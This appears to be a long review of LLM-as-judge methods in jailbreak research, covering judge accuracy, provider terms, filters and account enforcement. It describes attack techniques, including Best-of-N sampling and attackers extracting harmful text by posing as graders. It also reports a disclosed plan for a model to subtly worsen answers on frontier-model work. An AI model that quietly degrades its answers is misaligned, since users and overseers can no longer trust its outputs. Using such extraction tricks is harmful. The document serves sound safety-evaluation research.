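GPT-4o-mini made similar errors in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). Two of the researchers checked 100 answers that it had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe, without seeing its verdicts. The model was wrong about 14 answers, 13 of which were harmful answers it had called safe.

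The paper describes its published rates of harm as mild underestimates, but whether they are mild depends on the rate. If the 100 "safe" answers are typical, 13% of the answers the judge calls safe are harmful. A reported rate of 50% then means a true rate of about 56%, but a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 0.99 × 10% + 0.13 × 90%, or about 22%. The error is therefore largest for well-defended models, where most verdicts are "safe".

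GPT-4.1 also missed harm more often than it wrongly flagged it. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) compared its verdicts with those of human raters on 400 answers and found that it missed harm in 6% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The misses typically involved misinformation, rhetorical framing or subtle persuasion. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, missed harm in only 1.5% and wrongly flagged 3%, so a closed model isn't necessarily stricter or more accurate than an open one.

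Other results are more favourable to closed judges. Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 answers without seeing Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts. The person and the model agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether an answer gave unsafe help and 0.91 on whether it was a refusal. Agreement on unsafe help was lower for answers to Chinese and mixed-language prompts (0.82 and 0.81) than for answers to English ones (0.92). The target models could write at most 256 tokens, about 200 words, so the results provide little evidence of how the judge handles long answers.

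In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), three closed models used as judges were more severe than human raters. The human raters considered 65% of a sample of GPT-5's answers harmful, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged between 85% and 95%. For answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the human raters flagged 85% and the judges flagged between 90% and 100%. Each sample contained only 20 answers, so one answer accounts for five percentage points.

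Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed well with people in one study and flagged too much content as harmful in another, while Opus 5 understated harm in a third. The studies used different target models, prompts and definitions of harm, and any of these differences could change whether a judge overstates or understates harm. Researchers therefore can't assume that a closed judge always understates harm, or use a figure from one study to correct the rate published in another.

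### When trained classifiers raise false alarms

The largest set of human labels in this area mainly shows verdicts that overstate the harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used five attack methods on four open models, with 100 requests from HarmBench. They selected the answers that looked harmful using a trained classifier from another benchmark, StrongREJECT. People then rated 6,642 of these answers on a five-point scale, where 3 or more counted as harmful.

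The raters considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, so the classifier's precision in this sample was 22%. (The paper gives the correct counts but swaps the percentages, putting 78% beside the harmful answers.) A score of 3 on the raters' scale covered partial help with significant disclaimers, so the low precision is not the result of a scale that excluded answers with caveats.

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, could try a request up to 10,000 times and counted as successful if the judge flagged a single answer. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts, so the attack would almost certainly appear to succeed. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for precision and the lowest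 afterwards.

They also tested four other trained classifiers on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, and on average these did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right on 90% of Gao's 596 answers, but here it was right on as few as 45% for one combination of attack and target model.

The test was unusually hard because the StrongREJECT classifier had already marked every harmless answer in it as harmful. An ordinary test includes many plain refusals, which are easier to grade. Nobody labelled the answers that the classifier had marked as safe, so the 6,642 labels also can't be used to measure how much harm it missed.

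*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also found false alarms when it compared the trained classifier WildGuard with human labels. WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals. A study that switches from a lenient prompted judge to a trained classifier may therefore go from understating harm to overstating it.

Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add the harm that the judge missed, which requires also dividing the rate by recall. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's study, correcting for precision alone lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further below the true rate of 45%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not solve the problem of low recall.

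### Is a strict prompt to blame?

Gao told the prompted judges that they were strict safety classifiers and asked whether each answer "actually" complied. This wording could lead a model to flag only the clearest cases. Gao did not try other wordings and accepts that the prompt may explain some of the low recall.

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, used a plainer prompt on the same 596 answers, asking three newer open models only whether each answer complied with the request. They also tried the StrongREJECT rubric, which covers refusal and how specific and convincing the answer is, and their own method, called the reconstruction game.

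| Judge's recall on the 596 answers | Plain question | StrongREJECT rubric | Reconstruction game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Recall can be very low without a strict prompt. Two of the models missed almost all the harm when asked the plain question. The wording clearly matters, since the rubric raised recall for Qwen and Ministral but lowered it for Gemma. Some of the low recall under the rubric may come from Davis and colleagues' choice of the score above which an answer counted as harmful.

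Gemma's higher recall with the plain question partly reflects a tendency to answer "yes". In a test on labelled answers from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, Gemma found about 24 of 34 substantive harmful answers but also misclassified 13 of 34 generic refusals as compliance. Ministral misclassified none of the refusals but found only 6 of the harmful answers.

### Can the judge understand the answer?

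The reconstruction game provides some evidence about whether these models can read harmful answers properly. The model first sees only the answer and writes the request that the answer would satisfy. It then compares this reconstruction with five decoys, one at a time, and decides which of the two, if either, is equivalent to the original request. If the model picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons, the answer counts as harmful.

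With this method, Qwen 3.5 9B found 172 of the 270 harmful answers, compared with about 4 when it answered the plain question, and its precision rose from 0.50 to 0.85. It must therefore have been able to recognise many of the harmful answers that it had wrongly labelled as non-compliant.

However, the experiment doesn't show what caused the improvement. The game breaks one judgement into smaller steps and lets the model write a reason before each comparison, whereas the plain question allows only a one-word answer. The game also separates the harmful answer from the original request, so the model never has to read both together and state that the answer complied.

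Poor comprehension explains some results under the StrongREJECT rubric better than leniency does. On the SORRY-Bench answers, Ministral gave generic refusals an average score of about 0.40 out of 1 and substantive harmful answers about 0.39. A judge that was merely too lenient would still score refusals lower than harmful answers. Moving the cutoff would not separate the two groups, because Ministral scored them almost the same.

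Size alone doesn't explain the differences between judges. Phi-3.5-mini has about half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B but had nearly four times its recall. Gao ran all the judges in a compressed form to save memory, which might have affected some more than others. Gao found that the compressed HarmBench classifier gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of answers, but doesn't report a similar comparison for the prompted models.

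Answer length is also unlikely to explain Gao's results. The program cut every answer to its first 512 tokens, or about 400 words, but the HarmBench classifier received the same shortened text and still found 97% of the harm.

*Into the Gray Zone* attributes missed harm to long, scholarly answers in which a judge may overlook dangerous passages. Its own comparison with human raters doesn't support this, because all three judges flagged more answers than the humans did. Length may still cause misses in other studies, but testing this would require adding text to answers without changing their harmful content.

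JailbreakBench suggests that more capable prompted judges can avoid the problem. It found that GPT-4 agreed with experts much more often than HarmBench's classifier or Llama Guard did, and it chose Llama-3-70B, a large open model that performed comparably to GPT-4, as its judge. Prompting a general-purpose model therefore does not always produce recall as low as that of Gao's judges. But Opus 5 still disagreed with Karne's annotators, so greater capability does not remove the problem entirely.

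### Does safety training make judges milder?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests and add warnings might make it less likely, as a judge, to state that an answer provides harmful help, or more likely to give another model's answer credit for including a warning. The evidence for either effect is indirect.

The closest documented case of moralizing comes from *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), which reports that models asked to prepare hateful text for classification censored or paraphrased the words that made it hateful. In one example, the model apologised and declined because an explanation might spread harmful stereotypes.

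The models in that study were cleaning and explaining text, not judging it, but a judge that summarises an answer before grading it could soften the evidence in the same way. If the summary replaces specific dangerous instructions with a general description, the answer may look too vague to count as harmful help. A researcher could check for this by reading the judge's written reasons for labels that differ from the human ones. This would be possible with Karne's judge, which wrote a one-sentence reason for every label.

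None of the studies discussed here compares the same judge with and without safety training. An experiment could do this by editing an open model to suppress its refusals, then having the original and edited versions grade the same 596 answers with the same prompt. Davis and colleagues used such edited models, but only as targets. If recall rose sharply after the edit while precision stayed the same, safety training would probably be responsible for the missed answers. If both versions missed the same answers, the cause would more likely be the prompt or the model's ability. The experiment would also need a harmless grading task to check that the edit hadn't damaged the model in other ways.

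Safety training could explain the effect of the refusal sentence in Gao's test, since a safety-trained model has seen many examples in which such a sentence marks a safe answer. But any model that relies on the opening of a text could make the same mistake. Two human errors in Gao's annotation show that the mistake can occur without safety training.

### Instructions to ignore disclaimers

Benchmark developers recognised the problem of disclaimers early. In 2024, StrongREJECT's rubric instructed the judge to ignore disclaimers when scoring. SORRY-Bench, from the same year, labelled answers by whether they fulfilled the request, so a warning attached to usable help should not change the label. HarmBench's prompt likewise counts answers with caveats or warnings if the harmful behaviour also occurred.

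Researchers still use such instructions. Under the judge prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a response that opens with a disclaimer and then provides the harmful content counts as an "answer", not a refusal.

A harmful answer can also end with a disclaimer or refusal. *MetaBreak* (2025) found that SORRY-Bench's trained judge could overlook harmful text in answers that ended in a refusal.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that language-model judges have limitations when they rate irrelevant or useless answers. It also finds that older metrics that compare a text with reference texts can outperform these judges at fine-grained grading of harm.

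The rule about caveats in the HarmBench classifier's prompt may partly explain its resistance to the refusal sentence, but the classifier was also trained on labelled examples. Giving the same rule to Gao's three general-purpose models would help separate the effects of the prompt and the training. Karne's prompt had a similar rule, which explicitly counted partial and caveated help as compliance, but Claude Opus 5 still labelled as "deflected" many answers that both annotators considered compliant.

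## What providers' terms say about submitting harmful text

Anyone who uses a closed model as a judge must follow its provider's terms, even if no filter blocks the request. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly forbid producing harmful content or using their models for harmful purposes. They do not directly address asking a model to label harmful text that another model wrote. Microsoft's terms do restrict classifying harmful content, but they make an exception for some safety work.

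### Four sets of rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's services agreement requires business customers to follow the company's policies. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to November 12, 2026. Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on December 17, 2024. Customers of the Azure service must follow the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which Microsoft revised on April 1, 2025.

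| Provider | What it forbids | Grading or evaluation | Exceptions | Looser filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using its services for weapons development, procurement or use; circumventing safeguards; "unsolicited safety testing" | Allows model evaluation and benchmarking | Case by case, for specific partners | For approved life science organisations |
| Anthropic | Using its services to develop or design weapons; jailbreaking without authorisation | Not mentioned | Prior authorisation for jailbreaking; special contracts for some governments | For verified users in cybersecurity and life sciences |
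| Google | Generating or distributing harmful content; circumventing filters | Not mentioned | Possible on scientific, educational and similar grounds | Customers can adjust some filters themselves |
| Microsoft | Processing, generating, classifying or filtering content in harmful ways | Allowed for some safety work | Written into the code | For customers it approves |

Whether a provider's terms cover grading harmful text depends on their wording. Google's rule covers "generating or distributing" harmful content, and someone who submits an answer for grading generates only a label. OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons rules depend more on what the customer is trying to do. Microsoft's rule is the broadest because it names classification and applies to everything a customer submits, whatever the filter settings. Without its exception for safety work, many ordinary grading runs on Azure would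 be hard to defend.

### Asking for a label on a weapons answer

Suppose a researcher tests an open-weight model, and one of its answers gives real help with a chemical weapon. The researcher sends the original request and the answer to a closed model, which has to judge the answer "harmful" or "harmless".

OpenAI's rules probably allow a researcher to submit harmful text for grading. The researcher isn't developing, buying or using a weapon, and OpenAI permits model evaluation. However, that permission appears in the part of the policy about training other models and applies only within the limits set there. It may not override the separate ban on "unsolicited safety testing", a term the policy doesn't define.

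If the ban concerns tests of OpenAI's own systems, it doesn't affect this researcher, who is testing someone else's model and using OpenAI's only to grade the answers. If it covers any system whose owner hasn't asked for a test, it could affect many academic safety studies. It would then be unclear who has to ask for a test of a model that anyone can download.

Anthropic prohibits activities such as designing, producing, acquiring and testing weapons, but labelling an answer is none of these. It also prohibits deliberately bypassing its safeguards, for example by instructing Claude to produce harmful outputs, unless the customer has prior authorisation. A judge prompt may contain a jailbreak used on another model, but the researcher is quoting it and asking Claude for a label. On a plain reading, the request is within the rules, although Anthropic never says that grading is allowed. It does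 say that a block doesn't by itself mean the customer broke the policy.

Google's position is similar. Asking a model to label text doesn't generate weapons instructions, and sending text to a judge model isn't distribution in the ordinary sense. Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives examples of behaviour that suggests misuse, and most involve trying to generate harmful content or get around protections.

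According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan use of the Gemini API for violations, including "dangerous content", and Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days. These systems could flag a researcher's prompt even though Google's rule is about generating such content. Google may then ask about the use case by email. Google can make exceptions for scientific reasons, but the policy doesn't explain how to apply for one or who decides.

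Microsoft gives the clearest permission. Customers may submit and classify otherwise prohibited content to evaluate or improve safety systems and applications "for the customer's use". A company testing whether its own chatbot gives out weapons instructions fits this description well. A university comparing four open models for a journal article may not, because it doesn't plan to use any of them as a safety system or application.

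The exception also limits customers to using any resulting harmful content for internal evaluation and reporting. Publishing an attack success rate should not be a problem, because it contains no harmful content. Releasing the target model's answers could break the rule if that model also ran on Azure. A second part of the exception allows tests of Microsoft's own generative AI services, within the company's rules for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

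Microsoft also sells a classification service, Azure AI Content Safety, and sending harmful text to it for its intended purpose doesn't in itself violate Microsoft's terms. Using the service avoids much of the uncertainty about submitting the text, but it may not use the researcher's definition of harmful help.

Azure's filter can still block a grading request that the exception allows, which leaves the researcher without a label.

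### When labels become training data

Researchers sometimes reuse a judge's labels, for instance to train a classifier they can run locally. OpenAI doesn't allow customers to use its models to supply labels, scores or rankings for training a model meant as an alternative to its own, or to select or check the training data for such a model. The rule applies even if someone else trains the model, and it covers evaluation results that a customer later uses or supplies for this purpose.

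A laboratory could therefore use an OpenAI judge to measure its chatbot's attack success rate, but could not use the same verdicts as rewards when training that chatbot to compete with OpenAI's. The policy is less clear about using the verdicts to train a small harm classifier, which couldn't replace a general assistant but might count as a substitute for OpenAI's moderation tools. The policy allows exceptions in the customer's agreement, so the answer may depend on the contract.

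Anthropic's clause is shorter and broader. It prohibits using outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation, whether or not that model competes with Anthropic's. Read literally, the clause requires permission to train even a small classifier on Claude's verdicts. Publishing labels so that others can check a study seems different from offering them as training data, but neither company explicitly distinguishes the two.

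### Anthropic's filter for work on competing models

The same concern about competitors led to one of Anthropic's filters. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed a plan to subtly worsen answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. The statement appeared in the model's system card, a document that describes its tests and safeguards. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the statement "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

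Hidden degradation would be especially damaging in a judge because, unlike a block, a deliberately worsened verdict leaves no marker. After the criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the filter visible. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and give API developers a reason for the refusal.

These blocks now carry the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic ties the category to a restriction in its commercial terms and acknowledges that benign machine learning work can trigger it. Evaluation is part of developing a model, so the filter could plausibly stop a judge prompt that mentions a training run, or an answer that explains how to train a language model. A prompt that contains only an answer about card fraud and a request for a label is much less like what the filter is meant to catch. The studies of declines described earlier don't report this category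 separately, so how often it affects grading is unknown.

### Who can get looser filters

Through access programmes, providers check customers themselves instead of relying on their unverified claims about a request. These programmes cover cybersecurity and biology more fully than safety research.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 6, 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
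|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with offensive security teams | Penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical infrastructure | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | None |

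Grading isn't among the listed activities. Reading another model's malicious code to decide whether it works resembles malware analysis, so a researcher could describe it that way in an application. But by default the programme covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. A university that grades answers from other companies' models doesn't clearly fit either description. Grading for a client needs separate approval.

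Anthropic also requires data retention for most approved participants, and developers using its Console must assign the access to a non-default workspace. A grading script that runs in the default workspace will still be subject to the ordinary filters. Defense Access stops accepting API keys, the passwords that many grading scripts use, on December 15, 2026, so researchers will need another way to log in. Approved users may still have some permitted work blocked.

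Anthropic offers a Life Sciences Verification Program with adjusted safeguards for biology. Biologists need such a program because Fable 5 hands dual-use requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that, as a result, Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

One of OpenAI's programmes, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

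A second route, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open to vetted organisations. Its approved uses include biosafety and biosecurity, which could cover testing whether models give dangerous help. Participants may carry out only the activities described in their approved applications, so a laboratory that wants to grade answers would need to include grading in its application. The terms also refer to controls against insider misuse and a named person to oversee access, which a university can probably provide more easily than an independent researcher.

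Programmes for safety researchers mainly offer credits rather than looser filters. In 2025 Anthropic described its External Researcher Access Program as a source of free credits for work on AI safety and alignment, without access to non-public models. Another programme, AI for Science, gives up to $20,000 in credits over six months. On that programme's help page, Anthropic calls jailbreaking research crucial but doesn't exempt the people doing it from the usage policy.

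Verified access can also make results harder to reproduce. If one laboratory has looser filters and another doesn't, the same judge may grade 99% of answers for the first and 85% for the second. Readers couldn't explain the difference if a paper named only the judge model, so it should also report the access tier.

### Child sexual abuse material

The main risk of sending most harmful text to a judge model is breaking the contract with its provider. But possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even if the provider permits it.

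The providers' terms are also stricter. OpenAI reports apparent abuse material or related conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports. Anthropic reports material it detects, including AI-generated material, to the relevant authorities. Microsoft's rule clearly covers text, because it prohibits content that describes child sexual abuse, even where such content is legal. Its exception for safety work leaves the customer responsible for obeying the law.

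US federal law treats images and text differently. Its definition of child pornography covers visual depictions, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. Knowingly possessing or distributing them is a crime. As of 2025, the law gave a narrow defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but had no general exception for research.

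Written descriptions fall outside that definition, but obscenity law can still apply. The Supreme Court has protected possession of obscene material at home, but not sending it to others. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld convictions in *United States v. Whorley* that included text-only emails about the sexual abuse of children. Sending such text to an AI model for grading can therefore carry a legal risk that keeping it on a private computer does not.

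In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 make it an offence to make, distribute or possess indecent photographs of children. These laws also apply to computer-made images that look like photographs, and possessing certain drawings and other images is a separate offence.

Text can be illegal to possess too. The Serious Crime Act 2015 prohibits possessing any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. A target model's answer could be such an item even before anyone sends it to a judge model. Having a legitimate reason is a defence, but the accused has to prove it. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 can also apply to text that someone sends to others.

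In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can generate abuse images. The protection would cover only designated testers, so a researcher couldn't gain it just by calling a project safety testing. Authorisation also wouldn't oblige a commercial provider to accept the material for grading. Anyone without legal authority to handle this material should leave the category out of the whole test, because the target model may already have produced it by the time grading starts.

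### Should providers exempt grading requests?

For other kinds of harm, if a provider set its filters to allow any request that only asks for a label, the exemption would protect attackers as well as honest researchers. Anyone can word a request as grading, and a filter that processes a single request has little means of checking the claim. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in 2024 that attackers can extract harmful text from models by posing as graders.

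Researchers can reply that the harmful answer already exists, that the person submitting it can read it, and that the label "harmful" adds no instructions. This is a good argument when the judge only decides whether the target model refused, as in the GPT-5 study by Agnihotri and colleagues.

The case for grading harmful text is weaker when the judge rates how useful an answer is. Someone with 100 sets of instructions for a dangerous procedure, most of them wrong, could use the scores to decide which to try, even though each score reveals little on its own. A judge that explains its verdict may reveal more, since knowing what an answer lacks could help someone complete it.

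A provider could limit an exemption to requests that allow only two possible replies, such as "refused" and "answered". The judge model then could not write harmful text, even for someone who falsely claimed to be grading. The limit would exclude studies that need a detailed scale or written reasons, and the provider would still have to decide whether it wanted the most dangerous biology text on its servers.

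A provider that checks customers' identities doesn't have to rely on the wording of a request, but the checks take time and favour established institutions. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found companies' policies on independent evaluation "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers acting in good faith had to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts. The underlying study examined older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and Anthropic's two-day target for some cybersecurity applicants suggests that approval can now be faster. But Anthropic has no equivalent programme for researchers who grade answers about fraud or harassment.

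OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could state in their terms that customers may submit existing harmful text for labeling, as Microsoft does for some safety work, without weakening their filters. Researchers would still get no verdict on text the filters block, but they would know they were allowed to submit it.

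## Warnings and suspensions for people who test models

A researcher who follows a provider's terms can still receive a warning, because automated systems assess an account's requests before anyone asks what they are for. A blocked request leaves one item ungraded, but a suspension stops the whole grading run and may also cut off colleagues who share the account.

### How OpenAI escalates

OpenAI describes three steps in its developer guide:

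1. Automated classifiers sort requests by risk.
2. If an organisation (the account that a company or laboratory shares) repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI introduced this process with GPT-5, and the guide still names only that model, although its code examples use the newer GPT-6.1 Terra. The guide doesn't give the number of high-risk requests that leads to a warning, so a researcher can't know in advance whether a batch of 1,000 harmful answers would trigger one.

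A team that grades one batch in an afternoon and then stops might get a warning email but keep its access to the model. If nobody notices the email and the team regrades the answers with a revised prompt two weeks later, it could lose that access. This could easily happen in a large laboratory, where the person who reads the organisation's email may not be the one running the batch.

Automatic retries could add to the problem. Suppose OpenAI returns errors for 50 answers, and the grading program retries each one up to eight times, the limit that Hinkley and Najafirad used for unreadable output. The program then sends up to 450 risky requests instead of 50. OpenAI doesn't say whether repeats count towards a warning, but a program that never retries after a safety error avoids this risk.

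### Why safety identifiers do little for a research team

A *safety identifier* is a code that a developer attaches to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI advises developers to create the code by hashing the user's email address or ID, which produces a string that hides the original. If one customer of a homework app keeps asking how to make a toxin, OpenAI can block that customer's identifier without affecting anyone else's access. OpenAI's guide currently mentions only risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry as grounds for restricting an identifier.

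All the requests in a grading batch come from one team. If OpenAI blocks that team's identifier, the batch stops, just as it would if the organisation lost access, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. Splitting the batch across several identifiers would misuse the system, because each identifier should represent a single user.

Identifiers can still protect other people on the account. If a university uses one account for a grading project and a teaching chatbot, OpenAI could block the project and leave the chatbot running. But the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says only that identifiers make it less likely that one user's misuse will disrupt everyone else.

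### Warnings and appeals at three providers

| Provider | Before a suspension | What the company can restrict | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warning, sometimes with a deadline | One user, one model or the whole account | Link in the notice, or an online form |
| Anthropic | Warning tied to thresholds for the whole API account | The account, or an organisation it puts "on hold" | Form on claude.ai, after logging in with the banned account |
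| Google | May email to ask about the use case, or limit usage | The Gemini API and, for serious violations, other Google services | Link in the notice |

According to OpenAI's help centre, a warning alone doesn't restrict an account, and discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to permanent closure. But the company considers past violations when it decides on a penalty, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*. If a researcher doesn't challenge a warning, it could therefore count against them in their next project.

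Anthropic applies its thresholds across the entire API account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, so two projects that each stay below a threshold could together exceed it. Customers can dispute a warning by email before it leads to a ban.

Google lets authorised employees review flagged text and correct the automated classification, so a reviewer may notice that a classifier has mistaken a judge prompt for a request for weapons instructions. But under the most serious penalty, a researcher who grades answers from a personal Google account could lose access to services that have nothing to do with the research.

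Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one for every thirty appeals.

These figures cover bans for every reason, including signing up from an unsupported country, so they don't show how researchers fare. They also can't show how many bans were mistaken, because users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans in each period.

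### Cases involving testers

In September 2024, OpenAI warned users who tried to make its new model o1-preview reveal its hidden reasoning. It threatened to cut off their access if the violations continued. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, received one of the warnings. Ars Technica reported the warnings, and Landymore repeated the story for Futurism in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*.

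This case is better supported than most because the recipient is named and the wording was published, although the two articles don't independently confirm it. It involved warnings rather than bans, and they were triggered by requests about the model's reasoning, not by harmful text. A classifier might treat a judge prompt that asks for a detailed account of the model's reasoning as a similar request, and such a prompt can also trigger Anthropic's "reasoning_extraction" filter.

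The more recent cases are first-hand reports on OpenAI's forum. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, rfrisch, a penetration tester with 12 years' experience, reports receiving two warnings while using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build attack tools and demonstrate customers' vulnerabilities. OpenAI lifted the first warning on appeal but upheld the second, issued on 14 June 2026. The tester says the systems' owners had authorised all the work. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the report, and the tester doesn't know which request caused the warning.

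In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral student researching the security of language models describes losing an account after a "cyber abuse" flag. The student quotes an email in which OpenAI admits it issued the warning by mistake, but the student says the account stayed locked, along with prepaid credit and two years of conversations. Someone replied on the thread and promised to investigate the account. That reply supports the student's claim that there was a dispute, but not the explanation that an automated system was overriding the human decision.

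A third poster, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, was a software developer, not a tester, who received a warning about a day after using Codex to write an export tool for their company's own customer records. OpenAI rejected the appeal without naming the prompt or the rule involved. A grading team in the same position wouldn't know whether to change the judge prompt, remove a category of answers or look for the cause in another project.

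### Has grading alone led to a suspension?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a provider suspending an account for grading harmful answers. The closest is *OpenAI account Terminated after using trulens library!*, a post by a student taking an online course. The student ran TruLens, a library that uses a model to score another model's answers, and received a termination email the following night. The student was using the course's own PDF and list of questions, so harmful content is an unlikely cause.

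The student suspected the library only because of the timing. The account had also never used the API before, and the student had just added $5 to raise the rate limit. Either of these could have attracted attention, or the cause could have been something the post doesn't mention.

In the Google developer forum thread *Access to Google Cloud Platform has been restricted. why?*, a user named Eduzone reports that their access was restricted while they were sending batches of requests to the Gemini API. Another user describes the same problem and says that two appeals went unanswered. The purpose and content of the requests are unknown, so this isn't evidence about grading either.

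The lack of cases is weak evidence that grading is safe. Providers often don't name the offending prompt, so a team could lose its account because of grading and never learn that this was the reason. Teams that lose access to a judge may also switch to another one and publish without mentioning it. Large grading runs can succeed, though. Karne used Claude to grade most of over 15,000 answers to harmful requests, and the study then continued with a second target model.

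### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish conduct that meets certain conditions. Many software companies already make this promise to outsiders who look for security flaws and report them responsibly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending it to research on any harmful behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. Many of the paper's 23 authors had tested AI models themselves.

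The researchers reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and they found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic and Google have since published the appeal routes described above. Where companies protected outside researchers, the protection mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

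Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he tested whether its image generator copied existing works. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars and became harder as Midjourney banned credit cards and email addresses.

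The proposal has two parts because researchers face two risks. Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the terms that forbid their work and treat their access as authorised under US computer crime law. This would protect them from the company's civil claims but not from criminal prosecution.

A researcher with that promise could still lose an account, so the technical commitment deals with suspensions. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would also offer a transparent appeal, restore accounts it had wrongly restricted, and run an access programme with independent review of applications.

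### Would bad actors claim the protection?

Someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, not on whether they call themselves researchers. They would have to obey the law, report flaws promptly, respect privacy and avoid harming users, and be able to show afterwards that they had done so. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre (2024) argued that these conditions are verifiable and that security research has relied on similar ones for decades.

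This answer is convincing for the legal commitment, because a court can examine the evidence later and someone who misused a model would still face a lawsuit. It is less convincing for suspensions, which are meant to stop harm while it is happening. If a company waits for a review before it closes an account, a malicious user may already have the instructions.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell researchers from malicious users, and suggest two ways to handle this. A university or non-profit could vet researchers in advance and give them access through its own API keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the AI company could keep its usual enforcement but offer an appeal with published criteria and, ideally, independent reviewers. Vetting prevents more misuse, but it could exclude independent researchers, and companies might leave out institutions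 that criticise them. Appeals are open to more people, but even a successful appeal may be decided weeks after the grading run has failed.

The proposal also fits grading poorly. Its commitments cover good-faith research into the company's own systems, but a researcher who uses Claude to grade answers from an open model is investigating the open model. Anthropic could therefore adopt the wording in full and still leave this work unprotected. The technical commitment, as worded, concerns penalties on accounts, so a provider could honour it while its filters still blocked individual answers.

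### What companies and governments did next

Before the paper came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, though the scope remained unclear. Cohere already allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary by some of the paper's authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

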